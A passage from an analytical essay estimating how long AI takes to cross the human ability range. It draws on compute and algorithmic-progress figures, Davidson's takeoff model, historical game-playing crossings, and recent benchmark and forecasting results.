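| 2× | 1.0 | 2.0 years | 4.0 years |
| 10× | 1.7 | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 50× | 2.4 | 0.8 years | 1.7 years |

The interval is wide because the data are poor. One method is to pick a level of ability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and draw a line through them. Often only a handful of models fit, and the method has occasionally produced absurd rates, such as 30,000-fold a year. Another is to fit a statistical model to compute, ability and release date, but this requires assumptions that may be wrong, such as that every company has equally good algorithms at any given time. Across the published estimates for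 pretraining, the error bars run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

A single comparison between two models gives a lower figure, a twofold to fivefold improvement a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. At the high end, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* gets 16-fold to 60-fold from one method, though its author's overall estimate is twentyfold.

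Catch-up progress, in which developers reproduce an ability that another model already has, can be faster than the progress that matters for the crossing time. Some of it comes from distillation, where a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce an ability, but it does less to help the first model reach the top of the human range, because it requires a larger model that already has the ability.

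Adding the OOMs from compute to those from algorithms also assumes that an improvement multiplies efficiency by the same factor at every scale. Some improvements help more in larger training runs. In one experiment that Epoch AI describes, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design called the LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A company that adopted the transformer and then only enlarged its training runs would appear to be making algorithmic progress every year.

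The combined rate of progress in compute and algorithms can still describe the past correctly if the two advanced together. But the 4.6 years above may be too short, because that estimate slows compute and leaves the algorithmic rate unchanged. Slower growth in compute would also reduce the gains from algorithms that work best at large scale. The evidence for this is thin, because the experiment stopped at 10¹⁸ operations and its results had to be extrapolated by five OOMs to reach the scale of recent models. Epoch AI also notes that abilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than larger scale does.

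### Where compute cancels out

Greenblatt's 1.2 SDs per OOM comes mainly from comparing successive OpenAI models, and this makes the calculation partly circular. Suppose one model is *a* SDs better than its predecessor, used *b* OOMs more effective compute and came out *t* years later. The gain is then *a/b* SDs per OOM, and developers are adding *b/t* OOMs a year. If people span *S* SDs, the crossing time is

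S ÷ (a/b) ÷ (b/t) = S × t ÷ a

The amount of compute, *b*, cancels out, leaving the spread among people divided by the number of SDs that models gain per year. Anyone could work this out from test scores and release dates.

An error in the estimated growth rate of effective compute changes the width in OOMs but not the crossing time. On the virology benchmark, the leading models gained about one SD a year. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, that is 0.85 SDs per OOM, so a range of six SDs is 7.1 OOMs wide and takes six years to cross. If it grows thirtyfold a year, the gain is 0.68 SDs per OOM and the range is 8.9 OOMs wide, but crossing it still takes six years.

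In the exam comparison, the terms cancel less completely because Greenblatt estimated the difference in compute between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from those two models but took the annual growth rate from the wider trend. The use of effective compute is still somewhat circular, because researchers infer its algorithmic part from how well models perform. A jump in test scores can therefore count both as a gain in SDs and as a gain in OOMs.

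Greenblatt also proposes an approach that measures progress directly in years. In his example, AI takes two years to go from the level of a median employee at an AI company to that of its few best researchers, a gap of about three SDs. That is 1.5 SDs a year, close to the 1.4 that follows from his other figures (1.2 SDs per OOM at 1.18 OOMs a year). But the two years are an assumption, so the agreement suggests only that his assumptions are consistent.

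Calculating the crossing time from compute is still useful when compute growth is about to change. If models gain 1.2 SDs per OOM and growth falls from 1.18 OOMs a year to 0.70, the expected gain drops from 1.4 SDs a year to 0.84, which past test scores alone couldn't show. But if growth continues as before, a crossing time calculated from successive models just projects their recent improvement, so agreement with that improvement isn't evidence for it.

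Estimates from brain size and board games avoid the circularity because they don't depend on when companies released their language models. The brain comparison gives 2 to 6 SDs per OOM. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, a six-SD range then takes 0.9 to 2.6 years to cross. AlphaGo Zero's single training run gives 2 to 4 SDs per OOM, or 1.3 to 2.6 years. These figures best support a crossing time of one to three years. But the estimate from Go handicap stones, which is just as independent of release dates, gives six OOMs, or about five years.

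The brain estimate is independent, so it can be wrong about language models, and so far it seems to be. At 2 to 6 SDs per OOM, fifteenfold annual growth should raise models by about 35 to 105 IQ points a year. The best scores on TrackingAI's offline IQ test have risen by 15 to 20 points a year. At that pace, the 90 points from IQ 55 to IQ 145 would take 4.5 to 6 years.

### Davidson's takeoff model

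Tom Davidson made a similar calculation in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He starts the clock when AI could readily take over a fifth of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and stops it when AI could take over all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to run the AI in place of everyone who now does the task.

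Davidson's best guess is that the more capable AI needs four OOMs more effective compute to train, though he considers anything from one to eight plausible. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, and he guesses that two more improvements of that size might cover the gap, or about five OOMs. A comparison with brain size gives about two. A 10% larger brain is associated with about five more IQ points, so a tenfold larger one would add about 120, and a language model ten times the size needs about 100 times the compute. He lowers his estimate of the gap because it is hard to automate only part of a job, and raises it because some tasks may need a kind of training that uses much more compute.

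He then works out how fast developers would cross the gap. In a simple model without AI help, effective compute grows by about 0.5 OOMs a year on average, so crossing four OOMs takes eight years. Growth is faster at first, while companies can still increase the share of the world's chips they devote to their largest training run, and slows when that share reaches a limit. A fuller economic model with more bottlenecks lengthens the crossing to twelve years. Letting AI take over part of the research and raise investment shortens it to five.

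The median of three years comes from running the full model 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random. Davidson discarded combinations which implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research and development. This lowered the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3 and the median time to about four years. Allowing for AI research to be easier to automate than other work lowered the median time to 2.9 years. "Four OOMs in three years" therefore combines results from different stages of the report. With his best-guess inputs, including the four-OOM gap, the model gives a time of five years.

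The results also varied widely around the median. A tenth of the simulations that reached full automation by 2100 took less than 0.8 years, and another tenth took more than 12.5. After allowing for what the model leaves out, such as sudden jumps in ability and delays in putting AI to use, Davidson kept a median of three years but put a 10% chance on less than 0.3 years and a 10% chance on more than 20.

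The slide deck *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* reduces the calculation to a single division with three sets of inputs.

| Case | Gap | OOMs per year | Time from 20% to 100% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1 OOM | 2 | 0.5 years |
| Median | 3.5 OOMs | 1.3 | about 3 years |
| Conservative | 8 OOMs | 0.5 | 16 years |

The longest time is 32 times the shortest because the gap varies by a factor of eight and the speed by a factor of four. Davidson's median speed is close to the 1.18 OOMs a year in recent calculations, but he derived it differently. He took the previous decade's growth of about one OOM a year, reduced the contribution of spending from 0.5 to 0.3, and doubled the contributions of algorithms and cheaper hardware because he expected AI to speed up research.

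Some of the report's inputs now look slow. Davidson deliberately chose a conservative assumption that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 2.5 years, which is about 0.12 OOMs a year. Threefold progress a year is four times as fast. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, developers would cross his gap of four OOMs in 3.4 years without any help from AI.

### Why tasks are not people

Davidson's three years and the one to three years for the human range measure different things, because a range of tasks has different endpoints from a range of people. AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks need not resemble any person. It might translate and write code better than most professionals but be unable to run a small shop for a week. In his review of Davidson's report on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander considers whether an AI as smart as a "dumb human" would reach the 20% mark, then points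 out that AI could already write coherent, well-spelled essays, which some people can't.

The upper ends differ too. No one, including Einstein, could do every cognitive task in the economy at a professional level. AI at Davidson's 100% mark has to do all of them, possibly as many separate systems working together, but it only has to match a competent professional in each field. It could reach that mark without being able to produce general relativity. An AI that improved from ordinary physicist to Einstein would hardly increase the share of the economy's tasks it could do, since very few people are paid to do theoretical physics.

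The two widths need not be similar, either. Alexander uses brain size and neuron count to put the difference between dumb and smart humans at less than one OOM. On that estimate, AI could cross the human range in under a year with most of Davidson's four OOMs still ahead. At Greenblatt's rate, the human range is up to 7.9 OOMs wide, nearly twice Davidson's gap. Davidson's gap also depends on things other than differences between people. If employers found it easier to hand part of a job to AI, AI would reach the 20% mark earlier and the gap would widen, but the distance from the village idiot to Einstein would stay the same.

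## How long has AI taken to cross the human range in practice?

Before language models, AI usually took decades to cross the human range in a skill. Since 2023 it has covered large parts of the range in several skills within one to four years.

Most of the older figures come from AI Impacts. For each task, it looked for the dates when a program first performed like a human beginner and when one first matched or beat the best people. This method needs no compute estimate or exchange rate, but the result depends heavily on which people are chosen to represent the bottom and top of the human range.

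| Skill | Bottom of the range | Top of the range | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Rating of about 800, 1957 | Rating above any human's, 2006 | about 49 years |
| Draughts | Beats novices, 1956 to 1961 | Takes the world title, 1994 | 33 to 38 years |
| Go | Better than beginners, by 1987 | Beats the top-ranked player, 2017 | over 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beats a new player, 1998 | Beats a strong professional, 2018 | about 20 years |
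| Limit poker | Better than average, 1997 | Unbeatable, 2015 | 18 years |
| ImageNet pictures | Beats untrained people, 2012 | Beats a trained annotator, 2015 | 3 years |

### How firm the dates are

Chess has the best records, because players and programs have Elo ratings, and the gap between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner at about 800 and the best human at 2,882, the rating Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. The starting date of 1957 is poorly supported, because it comes from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave no source for placing a machine at about 800 that year. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but winning one match doesn't prove that a program is the stronger player, so AI Impacts uses 2006 as the end date, when the program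 Rybka reached a rating of 2,902. That gives a crossing time of 49 years, or 40 if the Kasparov match is used instead.

In 1956, Arthur Samuel showed a draughts program on American television that could easily beat novices. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* ends the crossing in 1994, when the program Chinook became world champion. Chinook had drawn six games against Marion Tinsley before he withdrew because of pancreatic cancer, and it never beat him. Most of these dates come from Wikipedia, where AI Impacts found enough discrepancies to call the data somewhat unreliable.

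For Go, the start of the crossing is even less certain. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, relies on informed guesses from David Fotland, who wrote a leading Go program, and from a Go wiki. These suggest that programs had passed beginners by 1987, but don't give a date when this happened. The end is more certain, because AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in May 2017, and by October a new version was winning 89 games out of 100 against the May version.

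The estimate for StarCraft, a video game in which players build and command armies in real time, does not reach the top of the human range. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, stops at December 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a professional who had come about 13th in that year's championship circuit. Ten months later AlphaStar could defeat 99.8% of human players, according to Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game Starcraft 2* (2019), so a few people were still better. Korzekwa also notes that AlphaStar compares less well with people when it is limited to giving commands at human speed.

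The short crossing in the table, three years for ImageNet, is based on the least human data. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled pictures, and the test allows five guesses at what each one shows. For the bottom of the range, AI Impacts' researchers and some of their friends, five people in all, tried the task and scored between 74% and 89%, with a median of 81%. The top is the 5.1% error rate of one annotator who had studied the categories (AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020)). Another study, *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, treats the same 5.1% as average human performance. It puts the top at half that error rate, which programs reached in 2017, and the bottom at about twice that rate, which they reached in 2013, so the crossing took four years instead of three. The poker figure is from the same study, and it starts at a better-than-average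 player because developers almost never tested their programs against weak players.

AI can also take a long time to cross a small part of the range. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* covers programs that diagnose an eye disease from photographs. The earliest, from 1996, caught 88% of cases, more than the average specialist's 82%, but it correctly cleared only 84% of healthy eyes, while specialists cleared 95%. In late 2016, a Google system did about as well as eight specialists. Johnson says AI took about ten years to go from just below expert level to slightly above it, though her own dates are twenty years apart.

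The crossing can look much shorter when it is measured for one project instead of a whole field. Scott Alexander cited Go as evidence for a quick crossing, because no program had beaten a professional in a fair game as late as September 2015, and by March 2016 AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. AlphaStar improved similarly fast at StarCraft. In early November 2018, the head of the project showed videos of the program learning to beat the game's hardest built-in opponent, and he thought it was a bit early for a public match. Within six weeks, it had won five straight games against a professional (AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*). But DeepMind had announced the project two years earlier, and other programmers had been writing StarCraft bots since the 1990s. A crossing time measured for the best AI at each date includes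 all of that work.

### What Grace and Alexander concluded

In 2015, Katja Grace concluded that narrow AI, meaning AI built for one skill, mostly crosses the human range slowly. Her evidence included about four decades of progress in chess, a similar pattern in Go, and about two decades of progress in backgammon. The clear exceptions she knew of were easy or very narrow problems, such as arithmetic and simple perceptual tasks. She inferred that general AI would also need some time to get from the level of the least competent worker to at least that of an AI researcher. If a general system is a bundle of skills that pass through the human range at different times, its overall performance won't rise much faster than the skills do. She also saw no clear reason why a more general method should improve faster than a specialised one.

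This inference is weaker if one improvement raises every skill at once. Training a larger language model can improve its law, mathematics and programming together, whereas a chess programmer's work did nothing for draughts. Progress in each skill then doesn't require a separate team of specialists, although the skills may still start from different levels.

Grace also doubted her own conclusion because chess, Go, poker and backgammon are similar enough that all of them could be exceptions. AI Impacts adds that past crossings are less useful for predicting the future if machines start improving in a very different way, for example by improving themselves.

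When Alexander first heard Yudkowsky's argument, he found it "really convincing" and thought the data supported it. By 2017, Grace's data had persuaded him that in one field after another computers had taken decades to get from mediocre to genius. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, he looks for an explanation consistent with both her data and the intuition that people are much alike.

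He accepts that Grace's point about harmful mutations explains why people differ. But he doesn't think it explains why the gap between an average man and Einstein should look large compared with the gap between a mouse and the average man.

Alexander then suggests that chess may be an unnatural task for a brain. He imagines a girl whose powerful gaming computer is locked so that it runs only Minecraft, and who builds a calculator out of Minecraft blocks. The calculator is very slow despite the computer's speed. If people play chess in this indirect way, bad players use almost none of their brain's capacity and good players use a fair amount, so the human range in chess would be wide even if brains are nearly the same. The range should then be narrow in tasks that brains evolved for. Alexander thought driving was such a task, since it consists of recognising objects and moving around them,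 yet self-driving cars seemed to him to have been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best.

Alexander also considered that machines may spend little time at a human level in anything. A self-driving car might have superhuman reflexes but be hopeless on ice, so that its average performance falls somewhere among human drivers. He thought this was true but incomplete, and he was still surprised that the average fell within the human range so often. A commenter on the post gave a good answer to a closely related puzzle by pointing out that people only hold contests between humans and computers in fields where both have a chance, which rules out tasks like compiling spreadsheets.

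The remaining possibility was that Yudkowsky's drawing is wrong and the human range is immense. On an invented scale, Alexander gave a mouse 10 points, a chimp 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI project that took five years to reach the chimp would then need about fifty more to pass Einstein at the same pace. He did not quite believe this, but he struggled to think of anything else that would make the range so wide. The idea also worried him. If evolution produced such a wide range in a short time, intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design exists, just as a hydrogen bomb is hard to invent but easy to enlarge.

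None of these explanations accounts for how fast computers were improving. A wide human range and slow growth in compute would both produce a long crossing, and we can't tell them apart from dates alone.

### Why chess took half a century

Chess has enough data for a rough answer. Neil Thompson, Shuning Ge and Gabriel Manso collected the ratings and computing power of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 for *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022). A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a rating 242 points higher. The human range, from a beginner's 800 to Carlsen's 2,882, is 2,082 points, which corresponds to about 8.6 OOMs of computing power. The computing power that programs used grew by 38% a year, or 0.14 OOMs, so crossing the range would take about 61 years at that rate. The actual crossing took 49 years, partly because algorithms also improved,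 but the estimate is close enough to be useful.

Computing power here means the number of positions examined per second during play, not training compute. Nobody trained these programs in the modern sense. The widths are therefore not strictly comparable with those for language models, but we can still use them to compare the two causes.

| | Growth in chess, 0.14 OOMs a year | Recent growth in training compute, 0.70 | Recent growth in effective compute, 1.18 |
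|---|---|---|---|
| Range of 3 OOMs | 21 years | 4.3 years | 2.5 years |
| Range of 8.6 OOMs | 61 years | 12 years | 7.3 years |

Slow growth in compute mattered more than the width of the human range in chess. If the range had been only three orders of magnitude wide, in the middle of the usual estimates for language models, programs would still have needed about two decades to cross it. If compute had grown as fast as it has for language models, programs would have crossed the actual range in roughly 7 to 12 years. That is still much longer than one to three years, so the width of the range also mattered.

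The figure of 242 points is probably too high for computing power alone. Later programs had better algorithms as well as faster computers, so a simple comparison between ratings and computing power includes some of the gain from algorithms. Thompson and colleagues attribute 88% of the variation in chess ratings to computing power, but they also mention a finding that a modern program on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played at Kasparov's level. Deep Blue's designers expected about 200 points from a tenfold increase in speed, and Grace's range of 30 to 60 points per doubling is equivalent to 100 to 200 points per tenfold increase.

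At 200 points per OOM, the range is 10.4 OOMs wide, and algorithmic progress has to be counted separately. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports an earlier finding by Grace that gains from algorithms in chess, Go and some other fields were about 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. If that holds for chess, effective compute grew by 0.21 to 0.28 OOMs a year, and crossing the range would take between 37 and 50 years, which is consistent with the actual 49. At the recent rate of 1.18 OOMs a year, the crossing would have taken about nine years, so the correction makes little difference. It would make more difference at 100 points per OOM, where the range is about 21 OOMs wide and would take 18 years to cross even at the recent rate.

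Chess required a lot of computing power because the old programs looked ahead through possible moves and replies, and the number of positions multiplies with every further move. If each player has ten options, looking four moves ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six moves ahead means examining a million. Each further move therefore multiplies the computing power needed by the same factor. Ratings rose in almost a straight line from about 1,500 in the mid-1960s to an estimated 3,200 in 2011. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) explains that exponential growth in computing power offset the exponential growth in the number of positions, which made the line straight.

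Good human players recognise patterns and ignore nearly all the possible moves, rather than searching this way. A program that learned to do the same might get much more out of extra compute, and Grace made a rough estimate of how much. A brain twice the average size is about seven SDs larger than average. With a correlation of about a third between brain size and intelligence, that corresponds to about two SDs of intelligence, or perhaps 300 Elo points. At that rate, seven doublings of size, or 2.1 OOMs, would cover the whole human range in chess. This comes to about four OOMs of training compute, using the rule that a language model's training compute grows with the square of its size. Grace called both of the underlying correlations problematic, and her estimate rests on the same evidence about brain size that leads to other narrow estimates of the range's width. Still, it offers a reason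 why an AI that works more like a person might cross the range faster than Deep Blue's predecessors did, even without faster growth in compute.

Practice widens the human range in chess, as it does in Go. A commenter on Grace's post compares this to further training a language model on British history. The model's history answers could improve by the equivalent of twenty years of AI progress, but this would reveal little about general ability. Competitive games may be especially misleading here, since people tend to choose games at which practice makes a player much better.

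In Go, compute grew about twice as fast as in chess. It roughly doubled every year from 1990, or 0.29 OOMs a year, and each tenfold increase was associated with a gain of 246 rating points. Go programs gained 84 points a year on average, so thirty years of progress is about 2,500 points, which corresponds to about ten OOMs of compute. At 1.18 OOMs a year, that much growth would take less than nine years. This estimate is less precise than the one for chess because compute accounts for only 49% of the variation in Go ratings. Go programs also improved greatly in 2006 with a new search method, and again when DeepMind combined search with neural networks.

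Chess programmers could not keep raising their spending as AI companies have. The cost of the computers behind the strongest chess programs peaked with Deep Blue's matches against Kasparov in 1996 and 1997, then fell. If AI companies' budgets also stopped growing, later crossings would be slower, more like the older ones.

### Crossings since 2023

Few recent cases have clear dates for both the bottom and the top of the human range. Competitive programming comes closest. In February 2022, DeepMind's AlphaCode, a specialised system that generated huge numbers of candidate programs, performed about as well as the median contestant. GPT-4 had a Codeforces rating of 392, below the 5th percentile of contestants, according to OpenAI's technical report of March 2023. In September 2025, an OpenAI system solved all twelve problems set at the world finals of the main university programming contest,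 where the best human team solved eleven. That result came about two and a half years after GPT-4 scored near the bottom of the range, and three and a half years after AlphaCode performed near the middle. University teams are not the best programmers in the world, so AI may have reached the top of the range later.

In mathematics, the GPT-4 report of March 2023 put the model between the 6th and 12th percentiles on one American school contest and between the 45th and 66th on a harder one. In July 2025, 28 months later, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, though some students solved all six. The GPT-4 percentiles compare the model with American teenagers who enter mathematics contests, most of whom are already well above the general average.

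ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles that depend little on knowledge. The solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new case. Human test-takers average 60%, and the best AI score in May 2025 was 3.0%. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and OpenAI's own table in September 2026 included a score of 95.0%. So AI went from almost nothing to far above the average person in at most sixteen months. These figures don't include the score of a weak human or of the best one, so AI could have taken more or less time to cross the whole human range.

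Forecasting has the longest series of direct contests between AI and experts. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, pays professional forecasters to answer the same questions as AI systems (bots) about events that haven't happened yet, so neither side can have seen the answers. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives a bot team's average score per question against a team of professionals, where zero means that they did equally well.

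| Season | Bots against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots fell further behind during the first year, then closed nearly the whole gap in less than a year. The questions change from season to season, so small changes in the gap mean little. If bots and professionals were equally good, a gap at least as large as the one in summer 2026 would arise by chance about 94% of the time. The results, which Wilson published on 1 December 2026, show parity between teams, not a win for the bots. Individual professionals took the top four places in a combined ranking and six of the top ten, down from nine of ten the season before.

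Other evidence from 2026 points the same way. In September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. A July analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI had caught up with superforecasters, the most accurate human forecasters, on a changing set of questions (Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but by August 2026 he thought they were close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*). He works with a company that builds AI forecasters, but the contest results support his view.

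In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. This is weaker evidence than the contests, because we are much more likely to hear about someone who makes a fortune than about the many who lose their stake.

No date is available for when bots reached the bottom of the human range in forecasting. The professionals' scores mark only the top of that range, which extends well below them. A 2015 study found that superforecasters could judge events 300 days away as reliably as regular forecasters judged events 60 days away. The two years from the third quarter of 2024 to the summer of 2026 therefore cover only the bots' rise from clearly worse than professionals to level with them.

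People who extrapolated earlier results did fairly well. Alexander recalls that they had long expected AI to overtake the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) reported projections that AI could pass its ordinary users by April and its professionals by mid-2027. By spring 2026, the professionals' lead had become too small to detect. Someone who assumed that AI would pass through expert level in days would have predicted that the bots would be well ahead by summer.

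On TrackingAI's offline IQ test, AI scores rose from about 90 to about 125, or from around the 25th percentile of people to around the 95th. This is the only one of these series that resembles a measure of general ability, but it starts above the bottom of the human range and stops below the top.

### Set against one to three years

| Skill | Earlier point | Later point | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
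| Competitive programming | Near the bottom, March 2023 | Above the best university team, September 2025 | 2.5 years |
| Contest mathematics | Low to middling school entrant, March 2023 | Olympiad gold, July 2025 | 2.3 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0%, May 2025 | 95.0%, September 2026 | 1.3 years |
| Forecasting | Clearly below professionals, 2024 | Level with professionals, summer 2026 | about 2 years |
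| Offline IQ test | About 90, early 2024 | About 125, first half of 2026 | a little over 2 years |

All five times fall within the computed one to three years, but most cover only part of the human range, which makes the match less impressive. The IQ scores rose by 35 points, less than half of the 90 between IQ 55 and IQ 145. In forecasting, the two years cover only the approach to the top of the range. The programming contest interval comes closest to a full crossing, at 2.5 years, or longer if AlphaCode marks the start.

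The choice of cases also favours short times. A crossing that began in 2023 and has already ended can't have taken more than about three and a half years. If a crossing that began then needs ten years, it is still unfinished and doesn't appear in the table. The older list has less of this problem because it covers half a century, but it consists mainly of board games and other contests that programmers liked to work on and that came with ratings. A fair sample would start with skills chosen before anyone knew how quickly AI would master them, and would probably include some slow ones. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* rated AI below human level at handling physical objects, except in specific tasks, and no better than average at summarising text after more than sixty years of work.

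Developers can also shorten a crossing by training for the test. ARC-AGI-3, the successor to ARC-AGI-2, puts the solver into a small game without instructions. In March 2026 every leading model scored below 1%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September under the standard conditions in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the test's format became public. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by much less on Witness, a private collection of similar puzzle games, and did worse than its predecessor in a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. The researcher who runs Witness thinks this is consistent with training on games of the same kind, though his test can't establish what data Anthropic used. If he is right, part of the jump on ARC-AGI-3 came from getting better at one type of puzzle rather than at reasoning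 in general.

Human baselines can mislead too. A score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 represents the second-best of ten people playing each game for the first time, not the average person. The scorers square the ratio of that person's actions to the AI's (The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*), so an AI that finished every level but always needed 26% more actions would score about 63%. A typical first-time player would presumably score below 100% as well, so AI may pass the average person on this test long before it scores 100%.

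## Is the human range small next to the road that led to it?

A crossing time of one to three years is 1.3 to 4% of the roughly 75 years since AI research began. This seems to support the claim that the human range is a small part of the whole road AI travels, and Yudkowsky has himself used calendar time to argue for it. But the share depends heavily on what is measured. In orders of magnitude of training compute, the human range is about a tenth to a fifth of the road so far. Compared with differences between animal brains, a range of several orders of magnitude is wider than the whole step from chimpanzee to human, whereas Yudkowsky drew the human range as narrower than that step.

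### Calendar time

The share of the 75 years that a crossing takes depends on the speed of progress as well as the width of the human range. If the range is three OOMs wide and effective compute grows by 1.18 OOMs a year, AI crosses it in 2.5 years, or 3.4% of the period. At 0.14 OOMs a year, the rate at which chess programs gained computing power, the crossing takes 21 years, or 28%, even though people differ from one another just as much.

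When progress accelerates, any recent stretch of it looks short next to the whole history. OpenAI went from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-3 in May 2020, which is 15 months, or 1.7% of a 75-year history. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute as GPT-2, or 2.5 orders of magnitude more. By the calendar, that step is as small as the one from the village idiot to Einstein, though nobody would call it a crossing of the human range. A better test would compare the crossing with the few years before it, when developers were working at a similar pace. The crossing is short next to the 1960s and 1970s mostly because computers were so slow then.

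The starting date matters too. Counting from 2012, when neural networks began to take over the field, one to three years is 7 to 21% of the time since. In chess the share is larger. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* points out that programs took about as long to get from the level of the worst human players to that of the best as computers had existed. Alexander wonders there whether the worst human players are about as bad at chess as anyone can be. If so, programs started out almost at the human range, and nearly all the work of building a chess machine lay inside it.

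### Training compute

Counting in OOMs removes the effect of acceleration, because an OOM counts the same whether it took ten years or one. The best-known neural network of the 1950s, Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, took about a million operations to train. Grok 4, which had the largest training run with a published estimate, took about 5 × 10²⁶. They are nearly 21 OOMs apart, so a human range of two to four OOMs is 10 to 19% of the total. That is several times its share of the calendar time, but still less than half.

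This division mixes two units. The human range's width of two to four OOMs is in effective compute, which includes better algorithms, while the road's 21 OOMs count only operations. At recent growth rates, operations account for 0.70 of every 1.18 OOMs of effective compute, so the human range spans perhaps 1.2 to 2.4 OOMs of operations, or 6 to 11% of the road. We can't convert the road to effective compute, because no amount of computation would have enabled a perceptron, with its single layer of adjustable connections, to write an essay.

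Again, the human range is a larger share of the road if the road starts later. Training AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the 2012 boom, took about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. Grok 4 took nine OOMs more, and a human range of two to four OOMs is 22 to 44% of that distance. If we take the village idiot and Einstein literally as the ends of the range and use Greenblatt's rate, the range is 7.9 OOMs wide, which is 38% of the road even if the road starts at the perceptron.

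All of these shares assume that an OOM is the right unit. If we count plain operations instead, the last two OOMs before any endpoint contain 99% of the total, so the human range would be almost the entire road. *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends the logarithmic scale because it is simpler. Benchmark scores plotted against OOMs rise along symmetrical curves of similar width, whereas the same scores plotted against plain operations give lopsided curves that are far wider for later benchmarks. This is a good reason to plot AI progress in OOMs, but it doesn't establish that the OOM that took a model from babble to sentences covered the same distance as the OOM that takes one from the level of a good physicist to that of a great one.

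Yudkowsky's line also continues to the right of Einstein, and the relative claim is strongest when we include that part. By the same post's estimate, a machine using the sun's whole output could have about 25 OOMs more computing capacity than all of today's AI chips. Adding those to the 21 OOMs already travelled makes the human range 4 to 9% of the total. The post also extends the IQ scale and puts the physical limit at around 2,000, which would make the 90 points from IQ 55 to 145 less than 5% of the scale.

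These numbers are very loose. The capacity of all the world's chips is not the same as the compute that goes into one model, and the IQ scale is well supported by data only up to about 145. Most of the 25 orders of magnitude would also take centuries to build, because the materials have to come from the giant planets. There may well be a long range of ability above Einstein, but its length doesn't affect how long AI takes to reach him.

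### Mouse, chimpanzee and human

The drawing marks its scale with animals, and neuroscientists can count their neurons. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* (2015) gives about 86 billion neurons for humans and estimates of 28 billion for chimpanzees and 33 billion for gorillas. A mouse has about 75 million. The last column of the table applies the rule that a language model's training compute grows with the square of its size.

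| Animal | Neurons | Distance to a human, in OOMs of neurons | In OOMs of training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 75 million | 3.1 | 6.1 |
| Chimpanzee | 28 billion | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Gorilla | 33 billion | 0.4 | 0.8 |

If these units matched the ones for AI, the drawing would be badly out of proportion. A human range of two to four orders of magnitude would be two to four times as wide as the step from chimpanzee to human in training compute, and four to eight times as wide as the step in neurons, so a drawing to scale would place the village idiot to the left of the chimpanzee.

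He plainly doesn't belong there, and one problem with the match is that you can't rank minds by neuron count. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times the human figure. The cerebellum, which largely coordinates movement, holds 97.5% of them. Only 5.6 billion are in the cortex, where people have about 16 billion. Counting only cortical neurons puts humans ahead of elephants but behind the long-finned pilot whale, which has about 37 billion.

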